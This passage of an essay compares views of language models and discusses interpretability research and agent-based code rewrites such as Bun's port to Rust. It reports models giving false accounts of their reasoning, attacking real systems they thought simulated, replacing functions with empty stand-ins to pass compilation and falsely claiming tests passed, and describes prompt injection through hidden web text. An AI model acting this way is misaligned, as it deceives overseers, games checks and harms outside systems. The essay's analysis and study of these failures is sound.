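The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the network had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them without such text to guide it. When asked about its own method, it therefore tends to give the answer a person would give.

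An engineer who asks an agent why it deleted a file will probably get a reason that a programmer might have had. That reason may be correct, but the model can produce it without any access to the actual cause.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is different, because it can affect the result. But the written steps aren't always the ones that produce the answer. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the user had hinted at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. The missing trace is weaker evidence than the backward reasoning, because the researchers' tools capture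 only part of the computation.

In a more serious case in 2026, according to Pierucci and colleagues, some Claude models were told they were in a simulated network with no internet access, but a configuration mistake let them reach other organizations' real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't reliably stop the attacks on them, so its stated belief may not have caused the attacks. Anthropic revised its earlier account of the incident and cautioned against inferring what the model believed from its writing alone.

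People also give false explanations of their own behaviour. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Psychologists call such sincere, plausible but false explanations confabulation.

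A false account of itself doesn't make a model alien, since people also misreport their own reasons. A false account of how it did a sum is more surprising, because people are usually good at reporting that. Someone who adds 36 and 60 and then takes away 1 can normally say so, even if they have no idea why they prefer one pair of stockings to another. A model's reports may therefore fail on subjects where people's are dependable.

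### Familiar concepts inside the network

Much of what researchers find inside a model is easy to recognize. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, including English, French and Chinese. Each time, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which later steps turned into a word in the right language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

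The model has something like the human sense that a name is familiar. Features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. It will answer that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize. The model can make mistakes when it recognizes a name but knows too little about the person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. When the researchers suppressed the features for familiar names and known answers, it declined to answer. People make a similar mistake when a familiar name gives them false confidence.

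These experiments concern short requests to a small model that is now two years old. The researchers needed a few hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of only tens of words. They are also more likely to report a feature if they can name it, and a name can mislead. But the features in the Texas and Karpathy experiments do affect the output, since altering these features changed the model's answers.

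### The assistant as a character

The strongest case for likeness is about the model's character. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues amounts to an argument:

1. To predict text by and about people, a model has to predict what people with different beliefs, aims and temperaments would say and do. Pretraining therefore teaches it to produce many characters.
2. Post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant.
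3. So people can largely predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what someone with its traits would do.

The argument distinguishes the network from the character it produces, as one would distinguish a novelist from a detective in the novel. Josh Batson, who studies the insides of models at Anthropic, told Scientific American, "The simulator writes the assistant character." Someone who holds the autocomplete view could accept much of this, because the model is still predicting text, but to do it well it has to predict how a particular sort of person would continue.

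The best evidence comes from training with surprisingly wide effects. When researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code without telling the user, it also began to express a desire to harm people. Training on code shouldn't have this effect unless the model was also learning what sort of character would write such code. When researchers used the same flawed code but had the user explicitly ask for it, the wider change didn't occur. A helpful assistant might well write insecure code on request. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

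Researchers have also found internal patterns that fit the argument. In GPT-4o, a single feature strongly influenced whether the model turned hostile after such training, and it was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Another study found an internal scale for how much a character resembles the assistant. The scale existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

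Some mistakes are hard to reconcile with a human-like character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then said it was correct after all and apologized. Marks and colleagues reply that an author can fail to write a character well. For example, a character in a novel might say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know any better. In their view, the model is simulating a sensible assistant but has conflicting evidence about how the assistant answers yes-or-no questions.

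That reply is plausible, but it could explain away any inhuman mistake, just as calling the model "alien" can. It needs independent evidence, for example that the language model also answers "no" too often to other simple sums. The reply also limits how useful the persona selection model is to engineers. The persona selection model predicts human-like intentions, but the ability to carry them out depends on the network, so an engineer could reasonably expect the assistant to want to fix a bug properly without knowing whether it can.

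### What might lie behind the character

On the rival Shoggoth view, the assistant is only a role that an inscrutable agent plays, so someone who knew the assistant's character still wouldn't know what the agent would do when it had a reason to drop the role. The operating system view, as Marks and colleagues call it, is at the other extreme. It holds that the network runs a simulation and has no more aims than the laws of physics do, so any goals belong to the simulated characters.

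There are also possibilities in between. Suppose a network has learned two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to produce a version of Alice who lies, or to produce Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system as a whole still conceals information the network has learned. An auditor who checked only whether each character was honest would miss the concealment.

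In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that usually marks a conversation. It treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and filled in the technical details that normally follow. This is some evidence against the view that the model is an alien agent pretending to be the assistant, because such an agent might have revealed aims of its own when nothing called for the pretence.

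In the other experiment, a user's message said that the assistant would do one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails, and broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the *user's* text. When heads meant an easy probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. It tended to favour the more agreeable task across 50 versions, while the same network before post-training was typically close to 50:50. Post-training had therefore changed more than what the assistant says, which counts against the strictest version of the operating system view. But the assistant's preferences may have affected the rest of the text, so this doesn't show that there is a hidden agent.

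Marks and colleagues don't think these results settle the question. They point out that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning, with no human games to copy. Training can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from human characters, and much heavier post-training might do so in language models. Developers increased post-training substantially in 2025. Marks and colleagues didn't notice the persona selection model becoming a worse guide that year, but this was an impression from working with the models, and they didn't measure it.

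### Anthropic's aims for Claude

If post-training selects a character, the developer can decide how human it should be. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic also uses the document in training. They describe Claude in words normally reserved for people, such as "wisdom", partly because they expect it to reason with human concepts by default, having been trained on so much human writing. They also think that encouraging "certain human-like qualities may be actively desirable".

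Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to think of itself as a digital human. They call it "a genuinely novel kind of entity" that may be humanlike in many ways but can lack lasting memory and run as many copies at once. Claude may also be unsure whether its reports about itself are accurate, which is reasonable given the addition experiment. They encourage it to work out what memory or continuity means in its own case rather than assume the human answer applies. They worry, for example, that a model that adopted human anxieties about failure might make worse decisions.

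*Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* questions whether developers should make models resemble people at all. Copies of a model share no memory, and many exist only long enough to do one small part of a job without knowing what the whole job is. A human employee knows far more about how others will use the work. As a partial answer, Marks and colleagues suggest giving models new characters to learn from. Few characters in fiction are comfortable with being switched off or can coordinate with copies of themselves, so developers may need to write some.

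The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic wants and trains for, but it says Claude may not always fit its description. It also covers only one company's models, and another developer could choose a more human character or a less human one.

### Concepts that people may not have

Pierucci and colleagues call a distinction a "xeno-representation" if a model uses it and people have no adequate concept for it. A mermaid doesn't qualify, because anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand the combination. By contrast, people have no idea what would lie halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In a network, both correspond to lists of numbers, so there is always a point halfway between them, but it could be a xeno-representation only if the network used it.

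Their counting argument is meant to show how many such distinctions are possible. The state of a network at a given moment is a list of activations, z = (z₁, …, zₘ), and Z is the set of all possible states. Every property, such as "a refusal feature is active", corresponds to the subset of Z containing the states that have it. A set of three states has 2³ = 8 subsets, and a set of N states has 2ᴺ.

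Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, whether they are in English, mathematics or code. People could put all possible finite strings in a numbered list, first, second, third and so on. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, Z is infinite, and Cantor's theorem says that

|P(Z)| > |Z|

where P(Z) is the set of all subsets of Z. It follows that no numbered list could include every subset, so some properties have no finite description at all.

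Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite. Every property therefore has a description in principle, if only a list of the states that have it, but most descriptions would be impractically long. A system with just 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰ properties. There are fewer than 2⁵¹ strings of at most 50 binary digits, so fewer than one property in 500 trillion could have a description that short.

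The mathematics is sound, but it shows very little about language models. It applies equally to a thermometer, if temperature is continuous, and nobody thinks thermometers use alien concepts. It also applies to human brains, so it can't show that models differ from people. The infinite version can't apply to any distinction a trained model actually makes, because the weights and the program that runs them are a finite description of everything the model computes. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these subsets are arbitrary and mean nothing to the model. They call it an empirical question whether any trained model uses a distinction outside human concepts, and their examples are hypothetical.

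Their better argument is that most studies start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and then look for it in the network. Such a search will mostly find concepts people already have. The familiar features found in Claude are therefore good evidence that models use many human concepts, but much weaker evidence that they use only human concepts.

### What an experiment would have to show

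To find a xeno-representation, researchers would have to start from the network instead of from a concept. Pierucci and colleagues set three requirements. The internal pattern must recur reliably, changing it must have a specific effect, and attempts to say what it means must keep failing even though the pattern itself is stable. They write the second requirement as

P(Y | do(ξ = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(ξ = z))

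Here ξ is the pattern, Y is a measurable outcome, such as which tool an agent chooses, and "do" means that researchers set the pattern's value themselves. Adding δ must change the probabilities of the outcomes. Researchers must compare this effect with that of random changes of the same size, because almost any large enough disturbance will affect the output. They should also confirm the effect on new data, since anyone who examines thousands of patterns will find some striking coincidences.

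Suppose a feature in a model is active for a broken promise in a dialogue, a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes a program's result. People might label it "expectation overturned". To test the label, researchers could ask volunteers to use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. If the volunteers do well, the feature has a human counterpart. If they do little better than chance, the label is wrong or incomplete, and the feature may not have one.

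The feature would only be a candidate xeno-representation, because the right label may be one that nobody has tried, as happened at first with the discs in the Othello network. A harder test would be to show volunteers hundreds of examples and correct their guesses. If they learned to predict the feature, they would have acquired the concept even if they couldn't put it into words. If many people kept failing, that would be reasonable evidence for a xeno-representation, though never proof.

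### Whether separately trained models agree

If models from different developers have similar internal organization, the cause is probably something they share, such as the world they describe or the human text they learn from. Pierucci and colleagues summarize a dispute over how far models do converge. Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the measures of similarity for the size of the models and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, though the models still tended to place the same items close together. Two such models might both place "violin" next to "cello" but differ in how far they place musical instruments from furniture.

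Local agreement between models makes it less likely that each has its own system of concepts that nobody else could follow. A further hypothesis is that features shared by separately trained networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains. But agreement between models doesn't guarantee agreement with people, because two models trained on the same internet data could both come to rely on a useful distinction that no person has noticed.

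Models may also be less likely to form human concepts when they learn from one another. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained together on a shared task developed codes that worked almost perfectly but that people could barely interpret. In another experiment, agents first communicated in human language but drifted away from it once training rewarded only success at the task. Teams of agents with a shared reward would therefore be a more promising place to look for xeno-representations than a chatbot trained to talk to people.

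## How engineers should work with a model under each view

Most engineers can't look inside the models they use. How they see a model affects which tasks they give it, what they check and what they let an agent access.

Suppose a company charges subscribers each month on the day of the month they joined. Someone who joined on 31 January pays on 28 February, as they should, but then pays on the 28th of every later month because the program adds a month to the previous payment date.

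One tempting repair makes anyone who paid on the last day of a month pay on the last day of the next. It fixes the case in the complaint and breaks others. In a year that isn't a leap year, the March payments would be:

| Joined | Correct date | Current program | Tempting repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 31 March | 28 March | 31 March |
| 30 January | 30 March | 28 March | 31 March |
| 28 February | 28 March | 28 March | 31 March |

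A correct repair stores the joining day and calculates every date from it, but even that can go wrong on release. If the company installs it on 29 March, someone who paid on the 28th may have to pay again on the 31st.

### Four ways to fix the bug

A programmer who sees the model as **autocomplete** finds the cause, decides on the repair and lets the model finish lines of code. The model receives little more than the open file, and the programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes a few seconds. But the usual way to get next month's date is probably to add a month to the last one, so the most likely completion may reproduce the bug. Autocomplete also saves little time. If the job takes 120 minutes and only 10 of them are typing, completions that halve the typing save five minutes. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* (2025), the software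 author Martin Fowler thought that most people were using models as fancy autocomplete, while those who got the most value let models read and edit files directly.

A programmer who **refuses** the output spends the full two hours. The team avoids code with uncertain copyright and keeps its skills in practice, but its programmers can make date errors too.

An engineer who sees the model as an **intern** writes a brief with the complaint, the billing rule and the file names, and asks for a patch with tests. How closely the engineer reads the patch depends on the model's record. If the model fixed a much harder fault in the fraud detector last week, a month-end bug seems safe to give it, and the engineer may only skim the patch. The brief will probably leave out things a colleague would know, such as that some customers have already paid for March.

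An engineer who sees the model as an **alien system** cares less about its general reputation than about its record on this kind of task. They take a dozen date bugs that the team has already fixed, have the agent try each one several times, and note which kinds it gets wrong. Perhaps it always gets leap years right but gets time zones right only half the time. Before asking for the patch, the engineer writes a check that applies the billing rule to the 24 payments after every joining date in a four-year cycle. That makes 1,461 × 24 = 35,064 dates, which a computer can test in seconds. The tempting repair fails this check. The old program was always right for people who joined between the 1st and the 28th, so a second check confirms that the patch doesn't change any of their dates. Neither check would reveal the double payment in March, so the engineer rehearses the release on a copy of the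 payment records.

If this preparation takes eight hours and saves half an hour on each later date bug, the team recovers that time after sixteen such bugs. For a single repair, a good brief and a careful reading take less time.

| | Autocomplete | Refusal | Intern | Alien system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The open file | None | A brief, as for a new colleague | A brief and notes on past failures |
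| Size of task | A few lines | None | What a person with the same record could do | What the checks can cover |
| Review | Every line | People's code only | Lighter as the record improves | Automatic checks, then a person reads what they can't cover |
| Permissions | None | None | Grow with trust | Set by the damage a mistake could do |
| Responsibility | Whoever accepts the line | Whoever writes the code | The manager | Whoever chose the checks and released the change |

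Managers take responsibility less reliably than the table suggests. In the ALEX-3 experiment, some took less responsibility for work when they thought an "AI employee" had done it.

### Small errors in long tasks

An agent that fixes a bug may take fifty steps, such as opening files, running commands and editing code. If each step goes right 98% of the time, the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the agent succeeds with probability

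0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

To succeed nine times out of ten, it would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

Checks can make up much of the difference. Suppose that a check after each step catches 90% of errors, never rejects correct work, and gives the agent one more try. The chance of getting a step right becomes

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.9976

and the chance of getting all fifty right rises to about 89%. Without the check, the model's error rate would have to fall to about an eighth of what it was to achieve the same result.

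Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. They recover from some mistakes when a command fails, and their mistakes often cluster because one misunderstanding affects many steps. For both reasons, the 36% figure is too pessimistic. But a misunderstanding can pass every check if the checks rest on the same misreading of the billing rule.

The calculation supports the autocomplete user's habit of keeping tasks short, but it also shows that checking the work more often limits errors. A manager who looks only at the finished patch, as they might with a trusted colleague, neither shortens the task nor checks the work along the way.

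### Asking three times

Fowler recommends asking a model the same question more than once and comparing the answers, and asking at least three times if the answer is a number. He adds that people shouldn't ask a model to do a calculation that ordinary code could do, though they can ask it to write the code.

Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time and a team accepts the majority of three answers. If the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

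0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If all three answers are always right or wrong together, voting adds nothing and the figure stays at 90%.

A language model's errors are probably partly independent and partly repeated. In Humanity's First Exam, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time. If a model always fails on 5% of questions and its other errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 94% of the time. Asking a hundred times instead of three could not raise this above 95%.

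Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Under the same assumptions, and if wrong answers match, three identical answers are still wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for a single answer. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one answer is wrong. For the billing bug, the engineer could have three copies write patches, run them on the 35,064 dates and look at any date on which they differ. If all three patches used the tempting repair, they would agree on every date, and the engineer could find the mistake only by checking the results against the billing rule.

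Someone who thinks of three copies of a model as three interns will expect too much from a vote among them. Adding a model from another company may help a little, but a test that doesn't depend on any model is usually a better use of effort.

### When delegation pays

The FrontierCode calculation counted prompting and review as one cost, but it is useful to separate them. For the billing bug, suppose that briefing the model takes 10 minutes, checking its work takes 20, and the job takes 120 by hand. If there is a 25% chance that the programmer has to redo the work, the expected time is

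10 + 20 + 0.25 × 120 = 60 minutes

which is half the time it takes by hand. If checking takes 80 minutes instead of 20, the total is 120 minutes and there is no gain. Engineers who want to delegate more should therefore look for cheaper ways to check. Shortening the brief can save ten minutes at most.

This leaves out mistakes that nobody notices until customers complain. If u is the chance that the released work contains such a mistake and L is what it costs to put right, the expected cost rises by uL. Suppose that refunds and apologies for a round of double payments take 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. The programmer releases such a mistake 1% of the time when working by hand, and 2% of the time after a 20-minute check of the model's work. Another 20 minutes of checking brings this down to 1%. The figures below are in minutes:

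| Method | Work, briefing and checking | Expected rework | Expected cost of unnoticed mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 120 | 0 | 60 | 180 |
| Model, 20-minute check | 30 | 30 | 120 | 180 |
| Model, 40-minute check | 50 | 30 | 60 | 140 |

Unnoticed mistakes cancel the hour that the short check appears to save, so the longer check is worth its 20 minutes. For a tool that only its author uses, L might be ten minutes, and the longer check would waste time.

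People with different views of the model will use different numbers in this calculation. A manager tends to estimate the chance of rework from the model's overall record. An engineer who has tested date bugs separately might know that the model fails on 25% of them overall but on 60% of those that involve time zones. For time zone bugs, the expected time even with the short check is 102 minutes before counting unnoticed mistakes, so the saving almost disappears. Someone who refuses the output may accept every number but object that the calculation leaves out harms they care about, such as the effect on the climate.

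### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in this kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May, for about $165,000 in tokens. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model that did the work, so Sumner has an interest in the result, but anyone can inspect the code.

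Sumner first talked to Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for converting Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. For each of the three, one copy of the model wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. At the busiest times, 64 copies worked at once. None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a list of things to fix. They did the same with failures in Bun's test suite. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

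The test suite was probably the most important verifier. It makes more than a million checks of Bun's behavior, and because it is written in TypeScript, it worked on the Rust version without translation. Before merging the code, Sumner made sure all the tests were really running. Willison (2026) also credits the suite with letting agents automate much of the port, despite the old rule against rewriting working software.

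The compiler is also independent of the model, but the reviewers were more copies of Claude. They received the change without the author's reasoning and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case they found plausible-looking code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. A separate context window evidently lets one copy catch some of another's mistakes. Sumner doesn't say how many the reviewers missed.

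Some of the agents' behaviour would have surprised a manager. When Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours. Agents sharing a copy of the code also disrupted one another's work with version-control commands, until Sumner banned those commands. Some tests used so much memory and disk space that instructions weren't enough, so Sumner had the operating system enforce limits, but the machine still crashed several times.

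By July, the team knew of 19 faults from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" runs the code inside it in every version of the program, while Rust's "debug_assert!" removes that code from the version that users get. One such line contained code the program needed, so a feature that updates web pages during development broke for some users but worked in the team's own builds. Elsewhere, an agent had left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.

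### From merged code to a release

Critics of the port pointed out that it wasn't finished when the code was merged. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) noted that Bun still had no new release on 27 July, and that open change requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The $165,000 also left out the test servers and the agents' work after the merge. If that work cost $10,000 a day, as Lockwood assumes, the total was approaching $800,000. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists a series of missed release dates and counts more than 5,000 open change requests.

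The stable version arrived on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release also fixed over 2,900 issues, added many features, and passed 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older system that Bun aims to replace, so the team didn't spend all of those weeks repairing the port. Outside companies now depend on the result. In October, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) announced that Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies, had switched to Bun 1.4.4 for its own code inside those tasks' containers.

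The critics are right that 11 days is a misleading figure for anyone planning a similar project. The port took over 15 weeks from its first day to a release that ordinary users could rely on. That is still far less than a year, but it includes a lot of work that agents couldn't finish at 1,300 lines a minute.

### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot runtime

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it moved its Copilot runtime, the harness that runs its coding agents, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the work, which took about 14 and a half weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the migration used about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, and that the team shipped 135 releases while it was under way.

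| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Time to complete the port | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Tokens | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Changeover | All at once | One component at a time |
| Main verifiers | Existing test suite, compiler, reviewing agents | Existing end-to-end tests, compiler, engineers' reviews, regular releases |

*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes a port that landed in 128 change requests. The existing end-to-end tests, which run the whole system as a user would, ran against the new code throughout. Toub gave each agent session its own copy of the code, and for one component, 15 sessions worked on separate branches.

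Replacing one component at a time makes faults easier to trace, because if something breaks after a release, the cause is probably in the latest component. Bun's port, by contrast, arrived as a single change of about a million lines. GitHub's changes were smaller but still averaged more than 6,000 lines each.

Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programs, although GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines, which would have taken one person 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, at 500 lines an hour. Reading every line of a change this size would use up most of the time a team hoped to save, so the team needs other evidence that the code works.

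### Why a rewrite is an unusually good task for agents

Engineer's Codex observes that a rewrite is easier to check than a new product because the old program acts as a specification for the new one. If the two programs behave differently on the same input, something probably needs attention. Comparing them can't settle whether a product needs a certain feature or how a screen should feel. Even in a rewrite, agents miss the old program's hidden behaviour, as the faults in Bun show.

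Other projects have used the same advantage. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that Bun's new TypeScript type checker is a port of an existing one and passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. In *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, Jaloza (2026) describes another Microsoft team that moved its runtime from Python to Rust while the service was live.

A Microsoft job advertisement went further, setting a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for replacing the company's C and C++. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen considers it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a codebase of several million lines in months. Bun's port shows that agents can write code at that speed, but not that a bank could do the same with a program that has few tests and whose original programmers have retired. The bank would first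 have to find out what its program does and write tests for it, which may take longer than the translation.

Fixing the billing bug is somewhere between rewriting a program and building a new product. The old program can serve as the specification for every customer except those who joined on the 29th, 30th or 31st, because it is wrong for them. For those customers, somebody has to read the contract and decide what the rule should be.

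### Genies, tolerances and a tool without a manual

Kent Beck, who created the software method Extreme Programming, calls a coding agent a "genie". The word implies both great power and the risk that people get what they wished for but not what they wanted. Claude's empty functions fit this description, because Sumner had asked for code that compiled. An agent told to make a failing test pass might similarly write a special case for 31 January. Beck also worries about changes that add a feature but make the program harder to alter later. Tests rarely detect this, so engineers have to check the code's structure and improve it themselves.

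The genie comparison leads to more specific predictions than the word "alien". It implies that engineers should ask how an agent could satisfy each instruction without doing what they meant, and add checks for those cases. But it may also encourage them to write long, defensive instructions for a model that would have understood short ones.

Fowler contrasts programmers, who are used to machines that do the same thing every time, with structural engineers, who build in a tolerance for things they can't measure. For a payment system, a tolerance might mean releasing the repair to 1% of customers first, or having a separate program block any second payment within 20 days. The block would stop the double payment in March even if the tests, the reviewer and the model had all missed it.

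Fowler also objects to the comparison with a junior colleague. Models would report "all tests green", but when Fowler ran the tests, some failed. If a junior engineer did this repeatedly, human resources would soon get involved. Fowler wrote this in August 2025, and newer models may report their results more accurately, but having the harness run the tests and show the result directly takes almost no effort.

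Karpathy comes closest to the alien view. In a December 2025 post quoted by Global Nerdy, he wrote that "some powerful alien tool was handed around except it comes with no manual", and that everyone now has to work out how to hold and operate it. In the same post, reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026), he attributed his failure to get more out of the tool to a lack of skill.

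Teams can write part of the missing manual themselves. Examples include Sumner's guide to porting Zig and a record of which date bugs a model gets wrong. These notes go out of date when the developer releases a new model, but a team that saves its test tasks can rerun them on the new model in an afternoon instead of having to form a new general impression.

### Practices on which the views diverge

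An experienced engineer might object that all this is ordinary good practice, whatever a team thinks a model is. The objection is largely right. People with different views agree that teams should give clear instructions, make small changes, run tests, limit access and hold someone responsible. Nicholson (2025), in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, calls OpenAI's coding agent a "true teammate" but keeps humans accountable for every line that ships. The accompanying demonstration was also a rewrite that aimed for complete compatibility with the original, so there was a clear standard to check it against.

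But the views still lead to different decisions, starting with what to do after a run of successes. Suppose a model has fixed 20 bugs in a row. A manager would normally start checking its work less closely. Even if those 20 bugs were a random sample of the work to come, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of them involved time zones, they are little evidence of how the model will handle a bug that does. An engineer who takes jaggedness seriously will therefore reduce checking only for the kinds of task the model has done, while one who sees the model as autocomplete won't reduce it at all.

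The views also differ in how to respond to failures. A manager explains what was wrong and asks the same agent to try again, as they would with an intern. An engineer who sees an alien system may throw away the attempt, change the instructions or the checks, and start again with an empty context window so the mistaken reasoning doesn't influence the next attempt. Sumner chose to fix the process that generated the code instead of repairing the code by hand. With 64 copies at work, one change to the instructions could prevent the same mistake in hundreds of files.

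Sumner often reasons about Claude as if it were a person, and explains the separate reviewers as a manager might, by saying that an author wants their own code accepted. But managers usually let an author explain a change to the reviewers, while Sumner withheld the author's reasoning from them. The idea of a reviewer came from human teams, but withholding the reasoning suited a system whose context engineers can control completely.

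The views also differ over what counts as an explanation. A manager who doesn't understand a patch can ask its author about it, and the answer is some evidence of whether the author understood the problem. A model's explanation is weaker evidence, as its account of adding 36 and 59 showed, but it can still help an engineer decide what to test. If the agent's explanation is that the patch handles people who joined on the 30th, the engineer can run that case.

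The difference over **permissions** may matter most in a payment system. Fowler passes on Willison's warning about agents with the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and the ability to send information out. An attacker could hide instructions in tiny white letters on a web page, and the agent might obey them. An agent working on the billing bug would meet all three conditions if it could read a customer's complaint, see payment records and send email. A human intern with the same access probably wouldn't send a stranger the customer list because a complaint contained instructions to do so, and a manager could reasonably trust the intern more after six good months. Six good months from an agent are no evidence of how it would respond to an attack that nobody has tried yet. It is safer to remove one of the three conditions, for example by giving the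 agent invented payment records, and to keep that restriction however well the agent performs.

Finally, people's view of a model determines what they attempt with it. Someone who regards it as autocomplete wouldn't have asked it to translate half a million lines of code, and few managers would give such a job to an intern. Sumner didn't expect the port to work either, but trying three files took little effort, and he could learn from the test suite within days whether the rest was working.
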